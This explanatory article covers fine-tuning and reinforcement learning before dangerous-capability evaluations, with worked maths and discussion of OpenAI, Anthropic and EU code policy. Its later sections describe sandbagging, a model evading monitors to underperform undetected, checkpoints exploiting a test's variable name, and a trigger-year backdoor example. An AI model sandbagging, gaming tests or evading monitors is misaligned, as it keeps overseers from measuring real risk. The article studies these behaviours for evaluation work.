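# Fine-tuning AI models by reinforcement learning before testing them for dangerous capabilities

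## What a model does by default and what it can be trained to do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Most of the models tested are large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run these tests before releasing a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they increasingly rely on outside evaluators as well.

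*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gave an early statement of the concern behind this practice, which is that a developer who trains a general-purpose model may unintentionally give it skills in deception, cyber offence or weapons design. As a rule of thumb, the paper treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. Because the rule assumes this, it doesn't consider how readily the model would help an attacker. Researchers study that readiness separately and call it propensity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction, with capability tests for what harm is possible and propensity tests for how likely it is.

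Default behaviour is what a model does when people use it as released, including refusing requests. Trained capability is what the same model can do after further training aimed at the tested task. The distinction matters because a test score mixes the two. If a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about dangerous biology, the model will do badly on a test of dangerous biology whether or not it has the knowledge.

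### Several scores from one model

The simplest way to test for dangerous capabilities is to test the released version of a model. A second is to test a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained not to refuse. A third is to add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model a memory, repeated attempts and tools such as a web browser or a command line. The fourth is task training, in which the developer trains the model further on the dangerous skill and then tests it. The last three are forms of elicitation, which is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance on a task.

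An invented example shows how far the scores can differ. Suppose a developer has trained its model to keep the secrets of stage magicians, and an evaluator sets it 100 questions on how well-known tricks work. The released model gets 5 right, because it declines most of them. The helpful-only version attempts every question and gets 45 right. The developer then trains the helpful-only version on a separate collection of questions about magic, and the result gets 55 right on the original 100. The whole gap between default behaviour and trained capability is 50 points:

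55 − 5 = (45 − 5) + (55 − 45) = 40 + 10

Refusals account for 40 of those points and task training for 10. The released model already had most of the knowledge of magic but refused to give it. An evaluator who had only the first and last scores might wrongly conclude that training had multiplied that knowledge by eleven.

If the helpful-only version still declines a few questions, refusals lower the middle score and also account for some of the 10 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though the company judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. All three tests must also use the same tools. If only the task-trained version could search the web, the 10 points would reflect both what the model learned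 and what it looked up.

Real evaluations produce similar gaps. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's released gpt-oss model scored about zero on one long-form biology test because it always refused. In July 2026 Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Opus 5 on covert influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused, so its score did not measure its skill. The helpful-only version, with its refusals removed, attempted the task but performed well below the level an autonomous operation would need. Testing the released model alone could not have provided this reassuring result.

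Some refusals come from safeguards around a model rather than from its weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic adds safeguards to Fable, including classifiers (separate programs that screen exchanges) that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted users of Mythos get looser safeguards. Two products can therefore behave differently by default even when their underlying capability is the same. A user can avoid Fable's classifiers by getting a different kind of access, without training the model.

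Developers vary in how much of this they report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies in a table. It lists tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as helpful-only versions for Anthropic and OpenAI. It lists nothing for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The table also summarises the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and suited to the people who might misuse the model, and it gives fine-tuning as one example.

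Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of tasks or examples. It can remove a model's refusals or improve a skill, and Wallace and colleagues treat these as two separate things an attacker might do. OpenAI uses the term malicious fine-tuning (MFT) for doing either to its own model, as a hostile user might, to measure the worst case.

### Supervised fine-tuning

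In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. The trainer collects questions with good answers, usually written by people or a stronger model. At each point in an example answer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually comes next in the example more probable. It repeats this for each token in thousands of examples.

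The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If an example answer about a vanishing trick continues with the word "mirror" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Adjusting the model to raise the probability to 0.3 lowers the error to about 1.20. Every token in every example provides such a correction, so the method is stable and takes fairly little compute.

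Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model what a good answer looks like, which is not always enough for the model to produce one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training models with small budgets, describes a model that he fine-tuned on thousands of records of people using a search engine. Many of the records showed someone reading poor results and searching again. When given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Imitation also limits how good a model can become, since even a perfect imitator only equals the person or model it copies. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gave this as a reason for training one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without any supervised fine-tuning.

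### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to score a model's attempts at a task, but no example answers. The model makes several attempts, a program or another model scores each one, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues had the model attempt each question 16 times. Simple rules determined the score, or reward. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it ran the code against prepared test cases. Over 10,400 training rounds, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

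Their method, group relative policy optimization, goes back to *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take eight attempts at one question, two of which succeed. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.

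- The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The successes lie 0.75 above the mean and the failures 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433.
- Each success has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73.
- Each failure has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58.

The procedure then makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Two other terms in the formula keep the model from changing too much at once. One caps the effect of any single update, and the other penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model. The model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

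A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65. If seven succeed, each gets only about +0.38, and the one failure gets about −2.65. In the basic version, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a single attempt's advantage doesn't show which step determined the result. The effect of individual steps can only be picked out statistically, over many attempts.

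RL can take a model beyond what it could learn by imitation, because the model may find an approach that no example contained. But the result is only as good as the scoring. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of questions the model answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. An evaluator who trains a model before a safety test runs the same risk, so a low test score may reflect a bad reward.

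### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0 and the standard deviation is also 0, so the formula as written divides zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, as in the version given in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026). Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the attempts. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the same happens when all eight succeed. In either case, only the penalty for drift still affects the weights. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), the spread of rewards within a group drives learning, regardless of how many attempts were wrong.

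For a hard task this matters a great deal. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.008

or about 0.8%. Roughly one group in 125 carries any signal, and the computer time spent on the other 124 goes to waste. Larger groups help somewhat. With the 64 attempts per question used in *DeepSeekMath*, the figure rises to about 6%.

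Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the case in which the model never succeeds. They gave a small model a puzzle in which it had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given endpoint, with ten branches of ten steps each. Plain RL failed. Three more elaborate methods designed for tasks where success is rare also failed, because each either needed an occasional success or became unstable without one. Training worked when they mixed in an equal number of easier puzzles, with five branches of five steps each. The model learned those first and eventually solved the hard ones too, with no change to the training method. The choice of easier puzzle mattered, because training on networks with only two branches, or with branches only two steps long, taught the model shortcuts that failed on the full-sized version.

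If a model's test score stays at zero throughout RL, the score alone does not show whether the model lacks the ability or never received a signal to learn from.

### Success in repeated attempts

The calculation for a group of eight is an instance of a measure called pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

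pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem one time in ten (a pass@1 of 10%) has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (its pass@10). A model that solves it one time in 1,000 needs 693 attempts to have a 50% chance of solving it at least once.

Evaluators don't know p exactly, so they estimate pass@k from a sample. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives the standard formula. Given n attempts, c of them correct, it calculates the probability that a random choice of k attempts contains no correct one, and subtracts that from 1. With ten attempts, two of them correct, there are 120 ways to pick three, and 56 of those contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

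For a whole test, the evaluator calculates pass@k for each question and then takes the average. Averaging the success rates first and then applying the formula can give the wrong score. Suppose a test has two questions, one that the model always solves and one that it never solves. Its average success rate is 50%, and putting that into the formula with k = 10 would give 99.9%. The correct score is 50%, because no number of attempts helps with the second question.

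Evaluators sometimes use pass@k to see how far a model's abilities reach. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses it this way, and explicitly not as a measure of practical usefulness. *The Flexibility Trap* goes further and treats pass@k as a ceiling on what RL can achieve, on the grounds that RL can reinforce only the correct solutions the model produces. The star-network result is evidence against taking that ceiling literally, because the model had no success on the hard puzzle at the start, and training on easier ones brought it within reach.

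The other purpose is to imitate an attacker who keeps trying. Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI reported pass@12 for GPT-5 on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden string of text to find, and that Anthropic reported pass@5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long virology tasks. How much a high pass@k means depends on whether the attacker can tell success from failure and can tolerate the failures. Finding the string confirms success in a capture-the-flag exercise, but someone following a faulty laboratory procedure may get no such confirmation. Wallace and colleagues argue that hundreds of tries may be practical for a well-funded group that searches public code for flaws in private, but would probably deter an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

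### What elicitation is supposed to bound

A score on a test is a step towards an estimate of risk. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from a group that works on AI safety, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper limit on how badly particular models could score on some measure of risk, in a particular setting. It breaks the procedure into four steps:

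1. Specify a risk measure. The essay's example is the number of backdoors (hidden security flaws) that a model inserts into a company's code over the period of its use.
2. Construct a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous activity or contains easier parts of it. In the example, researchers write programming problems in which the model tries to insert a backdoor while a monitor watches.
3. Elicit the capability. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
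4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to the original risk measure, with a margin for error.

Task training helps only with the third step. If a test is a poor proxy for real-world ability, a model's score will be misleading even after training has maximized its performance. For example, Anthropic plans to retire an automated biology test because it doubts that success on the test indicates success in a laboratory.

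The essay distinguishes two purposes that the third step can serve. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could get the model to do by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that the test did not. This includes the case of a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on the test. Both use much the same techniques but have different standards of success.

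For a human adversary, the evaluator compares the red team's labour and skill with the adversary's. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which has more people than the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably more skill per person. If that team cannot get dangerous help out of the model, the terrorists probably cannot either. Task training is relevant to the extent that the adversary could do it too. Anyone with the money and the data can retrain an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, but a customer who can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers cannot retrain it. In the magic tricks example, 55 is the better estimate for an adversary who can retrain the model, and something close to 45, perhaps with a scaffold, for a customer who has found a way past the refusals.

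Who has access to the weights matters much less when the concern is the model's own behaviour. The evaluator wants to know whether the model has an ability that prompting failed to show, and training is one way to bring it out. The essay compares prompting a helpful-only model with fine-tuning on the particular capability. Prompting is convenient because one helpful-only version serves for many tests, but the developer must still argue that nothing else is lowering the score. Fine-tuning targets the score directly. It requires separate training and test tasks, and an argument that whatever holds the model back on the test tasks also holds it back on the training tasks, where training can remove it.

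Both kinds of limit hold for a fixed situation, but scaffolds and training methods keep improving, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a red team that matches the entire machine-learning research community. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and respond to what it finds. After releasing the weights, it can still repeat the evaluation but can't withdraw the model. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing for severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's commitment to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best available scaffolds, and to match its methods to the access an attacker would have, for example by fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights. OpenAI still regards any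 single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

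## The case for training a model before testing it

Advocates of training a model before testing it argue that a dangerous-capability evaluation is supposed to warn of harm, so it should measure the model an attacker would end up with, which may differ from the one the developer released. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes a more general form of this view, calling for models to be tested at the upper limit of their abilities to avoid underestimating them. It mentions careful prompts and outside tools as ways to improve performance. Advocates of training add that some attackers can also train the model.

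### Weights that anyone can download

The argument is easiest to follow for open-weight models. A refusal rate describes only the released version of a model, and anyone who downloads the weights can make another version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain that someone running the model independently can leave out the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and can remove the refusals built into the weights by training it further. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer who builds in resistance can only hope to make undoing them laborious.

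Users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and researchers have found some variants trained for malicious tasks. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Most of the text models only had their safeguards removed, so they are weaker evidence that anyone would teach a model a difficult skill, which requires suitable practice tasks and a way to score them.

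A developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can stop distributing such a model, which makes it harder to find, but existing copies keep working and people can keep sharing them. The developer also can't monitor how people use those copies or close the accounts of people who misuse them.

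Testers therefore have to anticipate, before publication, what people will do with the weights for as long as copies exist. On this view, a low score from a model without this training is weak evidence about misuse. Suppose the developer in the magic tricks example had decided in advance to keep the weights private if the model could answer 50 of the 100 questions. The helpful-only version got 45, so the developer would have published a model that anyone with a suitable collection of questions could train to score 55. A high score is informative even without the training, because a helpful-only version that got 60 right would already have passed the developer's threshold.

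The same reasoning applies to safeguards that work by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. A filtered model will do badly on a biology test, but after an open release someone may try to put the knowledge back. Evaluators can find out whether the model would still do badly only by trying this themselves. Casper and colleagues call such tests model tampering evaluations and consider them necessary for judging the real-world risk of modified open-weight models.

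### Stolen weights

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose them to an intruder or a dishonest employee. The thief is then in much the same position as someone who downloaded an open-weight model, with no classifiers to block requests and no account for the developer to suspend. A model's capability after fine-tuning therefore matters even if the developer never plans to publish the weights, because it indicates how well the developer needs to guard them.

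OpenAI followed this reasoning in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first draft of its policy on severe risks. The company planned to rate each model's risk with and without safeguards. If the rating without safeguards reached "high", OpenAI would have to strengthen its security to prevent anyone from bypassing the safeguards by stealing the model.

Theft gives a model to fewer adversaries than publication does. The glossary of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one kind of thief, a non-state group roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. Such a group starts with no access to the company and spends several months and up to €1 million on an operation. To use task training, it would also need computing power and people who know how to train large models. A group that can steal a leading model won't necessarily have these,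 though it is more likely to than an ordinary user is.

### Fine-tuning services

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer supplies the training examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer can use the result without receiving the weights. Casper and colleagues note that several studies have shown models to be vulnerable to tampering through such services.

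The argument for task training also applies, within limits, when customers can fine-tune a model through the developer's service. They can use only the training methods the service offers, and the developer can inspect their examples, test the resulting model and withdraw it. To estimate a realistic worst case, an evaluator would train the model through the service, or under the same restrictions, and find out how capable a customer could make it at dangerous tasks before the developer noticed.

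### Closed models behind an interface

The argument is much weaker for a model that customers can only send prompts to, because they can't build the task-trained version. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 revision of the company's policy, rates biological, chemical and cyber misuse of such models as relatively low-stakes, on the grounds that people will probably misuse a model on a small scale first and the developer can withdraw it once it notices. This holds only if the small-scale misuse comes first. A series of small cyberattacks may well give warning of a large one, but the first serious misuse of a model in biology could already be a catastrophe.

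Access to a closed model can also change. A company may later open a fine-tuning service or publish the weights of an older model, and a test that suited the original release will then be out of date. Another reason to train a closed model before testing it, whatever access its customers have, is that the model might sandbag.

### OpenAI's commitment from 2023 to 2026

In its December 2023 draft, OpenAI accepted the argument with no exception for closed models. It wanted its evaluations to cover the "worst known case", meaning a model tailored to the domain under test. It would test base models with well-crafted prompts, as well as versions that were fine-tuned for "the particular misuse vector" and had no safeguards. The draft covered four domains: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Read literally, it committed OpenAI to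 training at least one special version of each model for each domain.

OpenAI planned to repeat these tests before, during and after a model's training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. (Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as computing power.) But it did not specify a method or minimum amount of fine-tuning. Either a short round of supervised fine-tuning or a long run of RL might have satisfied the wording, though the two could produce very different scores.

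OpenAI replaced the draft with its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), which matches the method to the access an attacker is likely to have under the company's threat model. The framework now gives fine-tuning only as an example of what to do before releasing the weights. For closed models, it no longer promises a specially trained version in every domain.

The new wording otherwise follows the distinctions above closely. Enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights of an existing model can trigger a new evaluation if the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. The wording fits theft less well, because OpenAI adjusts its tests to the access it expects people to have, and a thief's access is unplanned. OpenAI requires stronger security once a model reaches its "High" capability threshold. A closed model tested without fine-tuning could score just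 below that threshold and so avoid the stronger security, even though a thief could fine-tune it past the threshold. OpenAI could prevent this by including theft in its threat model, which the wording allows but does not plainly require.

According to a footnote in the same document, if OpenAI fine-tunes a model it has already judged to be below the High threshold, the new version will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. This rule is sensible for routine product work, but advocates of task training are worried about someone fine-tuning a model specifically to raise a dangerous capability.

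The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework was still in use in the autumn of 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In the new document's sections on analysing and accepting risk, OpenAI promises state-of-the-art evaluations but doesn't mention fine-tuning. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it needed an approach broader than the existing framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it nevertheless applied that framework to its Astra model. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company's work on a further framework, for structured arguments that a training run is safe.

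### Criticism of company practice in 2025

In a 2025 post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argued that developers were underestimating the risks their models could pose because they left important versions untested. These are versions that a company deliberately trains to find the limit of a dangerous ability, such as designing a new bioweapon.

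According to the post, OpenAI was the only company that had committed to this kind of testing. The author called the commitment "truly laudable and great" but, after reviewing the company's public reports, could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping it. The post describes testing task-specific versions to understand worst cases, which fits the 2023 draft better than the narrower 2025 revision. OpenAI did train gpt-oss on specific tasks before releasing its weights in 2025, but because the model was open-weight, even the revision called for fine-tuning it.

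The author wanted all leading companies to do the same, and suggested smaller improvements for those unwilling or unable to. Public reports include only what a company chose to publish, so the review could show that evidence was lacking but could not rule out unreported tests.

One commenter, who had been on a team that helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, was surprised and sad almost three years later that task-specific fine-tuning was "still not the norm". The commenter recalled warning colleagues that the whole effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it, presumably because a low score on a weak test can give people unjustified confidence. The colleagues had agreed, and had planned to use weaker methods for the time being. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that some of the people who designed these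 evaluations saw testing without fine-tuning as a temporary measure.

Another reader objected that nobody can test the most capable version of a model at release, because people go on building better scaffolds and fine-tuned versions afterwards. The author largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have versions specialised for a domain, which they use internally and do not seem to test. Testing those would at least not require a company to create anything new.

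Readers and the author discussed the post beneath it, but the companies did not respond. The closest thing to a reply is a principle in OpenAI's 2025 framework that the testing method should match the attacker's access. A company that accepts this principle can defend not fine-tuning a closed model before testing it, but can't use the same defence for an open-weight model, which anyone with the means can fine-tune.

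### What the European code requires

The EU code includes a similar principle, but following the code is optional. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

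Appendix 3.2 of *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires signatories to use techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation, in which the evaluator fails to bring out an ability the model has, and the risk of the model deceiving the evaluator during the test, including by sandbagging. The appendix gives fine-tuning only as an example of such techniques, so a signatory that doesn't fine-tune may still comply.

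At a minimum, signatories must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Their testing must also match the way they expect people to use the model, for instance by giving it equivalent tools. For an open-weight model, the first obligation comes close to requiring task training if the scenario includes somebody able to do it. For a closed model, whether it does so depends on the scenarios the developer has identified. Another appendix lists theft of a model and removal of its guardrails as possible sources of risk that signatories must consider. A developer that finds theft plausible would therefore have reason to test what a thief could train the model to do.

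The code also requires developers to test any safeguard they rely on under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Evaluation teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. These provisions don't specify how much task training is enough. An evaluator could spend the whole period on prompts and scaffolds, or most of it on a training run that fails because the reward was badly chosen.

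### Gaps in biological evaluations

In October 2026, the AI policy research organisation GovAI published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. It found that, under these requirements, developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules.

Outsiders can't easily compare developers, because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Differences in elicitation make comparison even harder. If one company reports the score of a helpful-only model and another reports the score of a model trained on biology tasks, the gap may come from the models or from the training. GovAI wants companies to use a standard format to report biological uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do.

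GovAI also found that evaluations have focused on ordinary public releases and less consistently covered other kinds of access that could change the risk. Its main example is trusted access programmes, which give selected users access on different terms. If those terms include looser safeguards, testing the public version may reveal little about what a trusted user could do, even if that user never trains the model. Evaluating these programmes is one of GovAI's five priorities.

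The last gap is that regulators can see little of how a developer monitors new evidence of biological risk, passes it up to decision-makers and responds to it, before or after release. GovAI recommends processes for monitoring and reporting incidents, and asks developers to specify a response for each capability threshold. Some of its nine recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revision of the code.

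## The case for testing without training on the task

Most customers of a closed model can only send it prompts. The case against training such a model on the task is that a developer can learn enough by testing a helpful-only version with good prompts, tools and a scaffold. This setup already gives the evaluator more than almost any customer has. A customer who jailbreaks the released model (finds prompts that get past its refusals) at best gets what the evaluator starts with. The helpful-only version also approximates the model available to customers in trusted access programmes, which have looser safeguards.

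In the magic tricks example, a developer who acts on the task-trained score of 55 instead of the helpful-only score of 45 restricts the model because of ten answers that these customers could never get from it.

### What task training costs

A developer can reuse one helpful-only version across tests, but task training requires a separate version for each skill, and the developer must repeat that training if the model changes during testing. Such changes are common. *SecureBio's GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a single assessment in which SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had access to several checkpoints (saved versions) of one OpenAI model.

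Removing a model's refusals takes less work than training it on a difficult task. Redwood Research points out that removing refusals takes very few examples, because "do not refuse" is a simple rule. A difficult task takes more examples, and for supervised fine-tuning people generally have to write them. A person might spend a week writing an answer that a model generates in five minutes. A developer with only a handful of examples may find that the training doesn't bring out the skill.

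The size of existing tests gives an idea of how scarce expert material is. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with just 60 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on it. The usual 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which gives about 12 percentage points here. If OpenAI trained on half the questions and tested on the other 30, the margin would grow to about 17 points. Writing new questions would avoid this, but the same few experts would have to write them.

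The main difficulty with RL is the number of attempts it requires. In one test, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in a web browser, with up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the job). Its first working attack took 29 hours. A group of eight attempts of that length would take 232 hours of running time, and RL usually needs thousands of groups. An evaluator would have to train on shorter tasks and hope that the skill carried over.

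Computing costs are a better reason for an outside evaluator to skip training on the task than for a large developer, which already trains its models by RL. Expert time is scarce for both. Training on the task also leaves the developer with a more dangerous model than the original, and it then has to guard that model.

### Training too close to the test

If the practice tasks closely resemble the test, the model may learn the skill from the evaluation. Redwood Research's example is a test of whether a model can evade safety testing by misbehaving only when the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Direct training could probably teach even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to do this, so success afterwards would be little evidence of what the original model could do. Less similar practice tasks reduce the problem, but a model could then do well on them and still underperform on the test.

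Training can also reward a model for exploiting faults in a test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim checkpoints inferred from a variable name in the testing software that only one would. RL on that test could have reinforced this trick along with any real knowledge of proteins.

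If the model learned a skill during fine-tuning, its score afterward overestimates what a customer who can only send prompts could get it to do. The skill is still real, though, and an attacker who can fine-tune the model could teach it too.

### The premises behind relying on prompts

Limited access and high costs give a developer reasons to prefer prompting, but they don't show that prompting brings out everything the model can do. Redwood Research sets out the argument that a developer could make for this:

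1. The developer has adequately listed the ways in which the model might underperform when prompted.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of them.
3. The rest are unlikely.

The essay's list contains sandbagging, harm aversion and human imitation. Harm aversion is a reluctance to do dangerous tasks that persists even after the developer has trained the model to be helpful only. Human imitation means doing a task as a person would when another approach would suit the model better. This can matter because models often work differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for example, models checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. The list is explicitly incomplete, and a developer can't prove that any such list covers everything. Unfamiliarity with the test's tools would be a reasonable addition.

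Helpful-only training can remove a behaviour only if the behaviour appears during that training. Harm aversion probably does, since it affects dangerous tasks in general and the developer can include a few of them. Sandbagging could be much more selective. Suppose the training uses 5,000 tasks chosen at random from everything the model might do. If the model underperforms on one task in 100, about 50 examples will turn up. If it underperforms on only one in 10,000, the chance that even one turns up is

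1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

so the training will more likely than not miss the behaviour entirely. The tasks on which a model has most reason to sandbag are the capability tests themselves, which may be exactly such a small group. The argument for prompting therefore depends heavily on the premise that selective sandbagging is unlikely.

### Whether sandbagging is still unlikely

That premise is safer for less capable models. Redwood Research judged the models of its time incapable of targeted sandbagging, and thought that a developer who could justify this judgement probably didn't need task training. It suggested three kinds of evidence: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and its pattern of strengths and weaknesses looks normal.

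When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, so a developer can no longer assume that its best models lack this ability. The result is not evidence that the model is inclined to underperform without instruction. In its alignment tests, OpenAI found the model less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

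Recent models also recognise tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's next system card, reports the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The biology results made him worry about sandbagging, though more because of a general concern than because of the scores. A model must recognise tests to underperform only on them, but most of what a model does with that knowledge may be harmless.

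Score trends across successive models offer little reassurance either. On World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6% and GPT-6 Astra 61.6%. *SecureBio's GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report (2026)* records a further fall for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though its virology scores rose. On OpenAI's protein-binding test, the score fell from 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The helpful-only version also scored zero, so refusals probably don't explain the drop. Sandbagging could cause such drops, but so could ordinary changes in training or a bad test, and OpenAI is retiring the protein test. When scores vary this much without sandbagging, it would be hard to spot a model that sandbagged only on certain tests.

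The premise therefore no longer holds as a claim about what models are unable to do. A developer in late 2026 has to argue instead that its model is not inclined to sandbag, or that monitors would catch it. Evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute makes the monitoring argument harder to defend. When its researchers asked models to obey constraints on what they wrote in their reasoning, GPT-6 Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute did not test whether GPT-6 Astra evades monitors. Training on the task is another possible answer to sandbagging, and researchers have tried it on models built to hide an ability.

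### What developers report

OpenAI elicited GPT-6 Astra's abilities with prompts and scaffolds, and noted that other methods, including fine-tuning, might elicit greater abilities. The biology and cybersecurity sections of the system card do not mention training the model on the test tasks.

OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns help for novices in creating known threats. In tests related to that threshold, OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of the 60 laboratory questions correctly and refused 16, so this raised its score from 63.3% to 90%. The expert benchmark was 80%, so the adjustment moved the model from below it to above it. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Both methods rely on assumptions about how the model would have done on the questions it refused.

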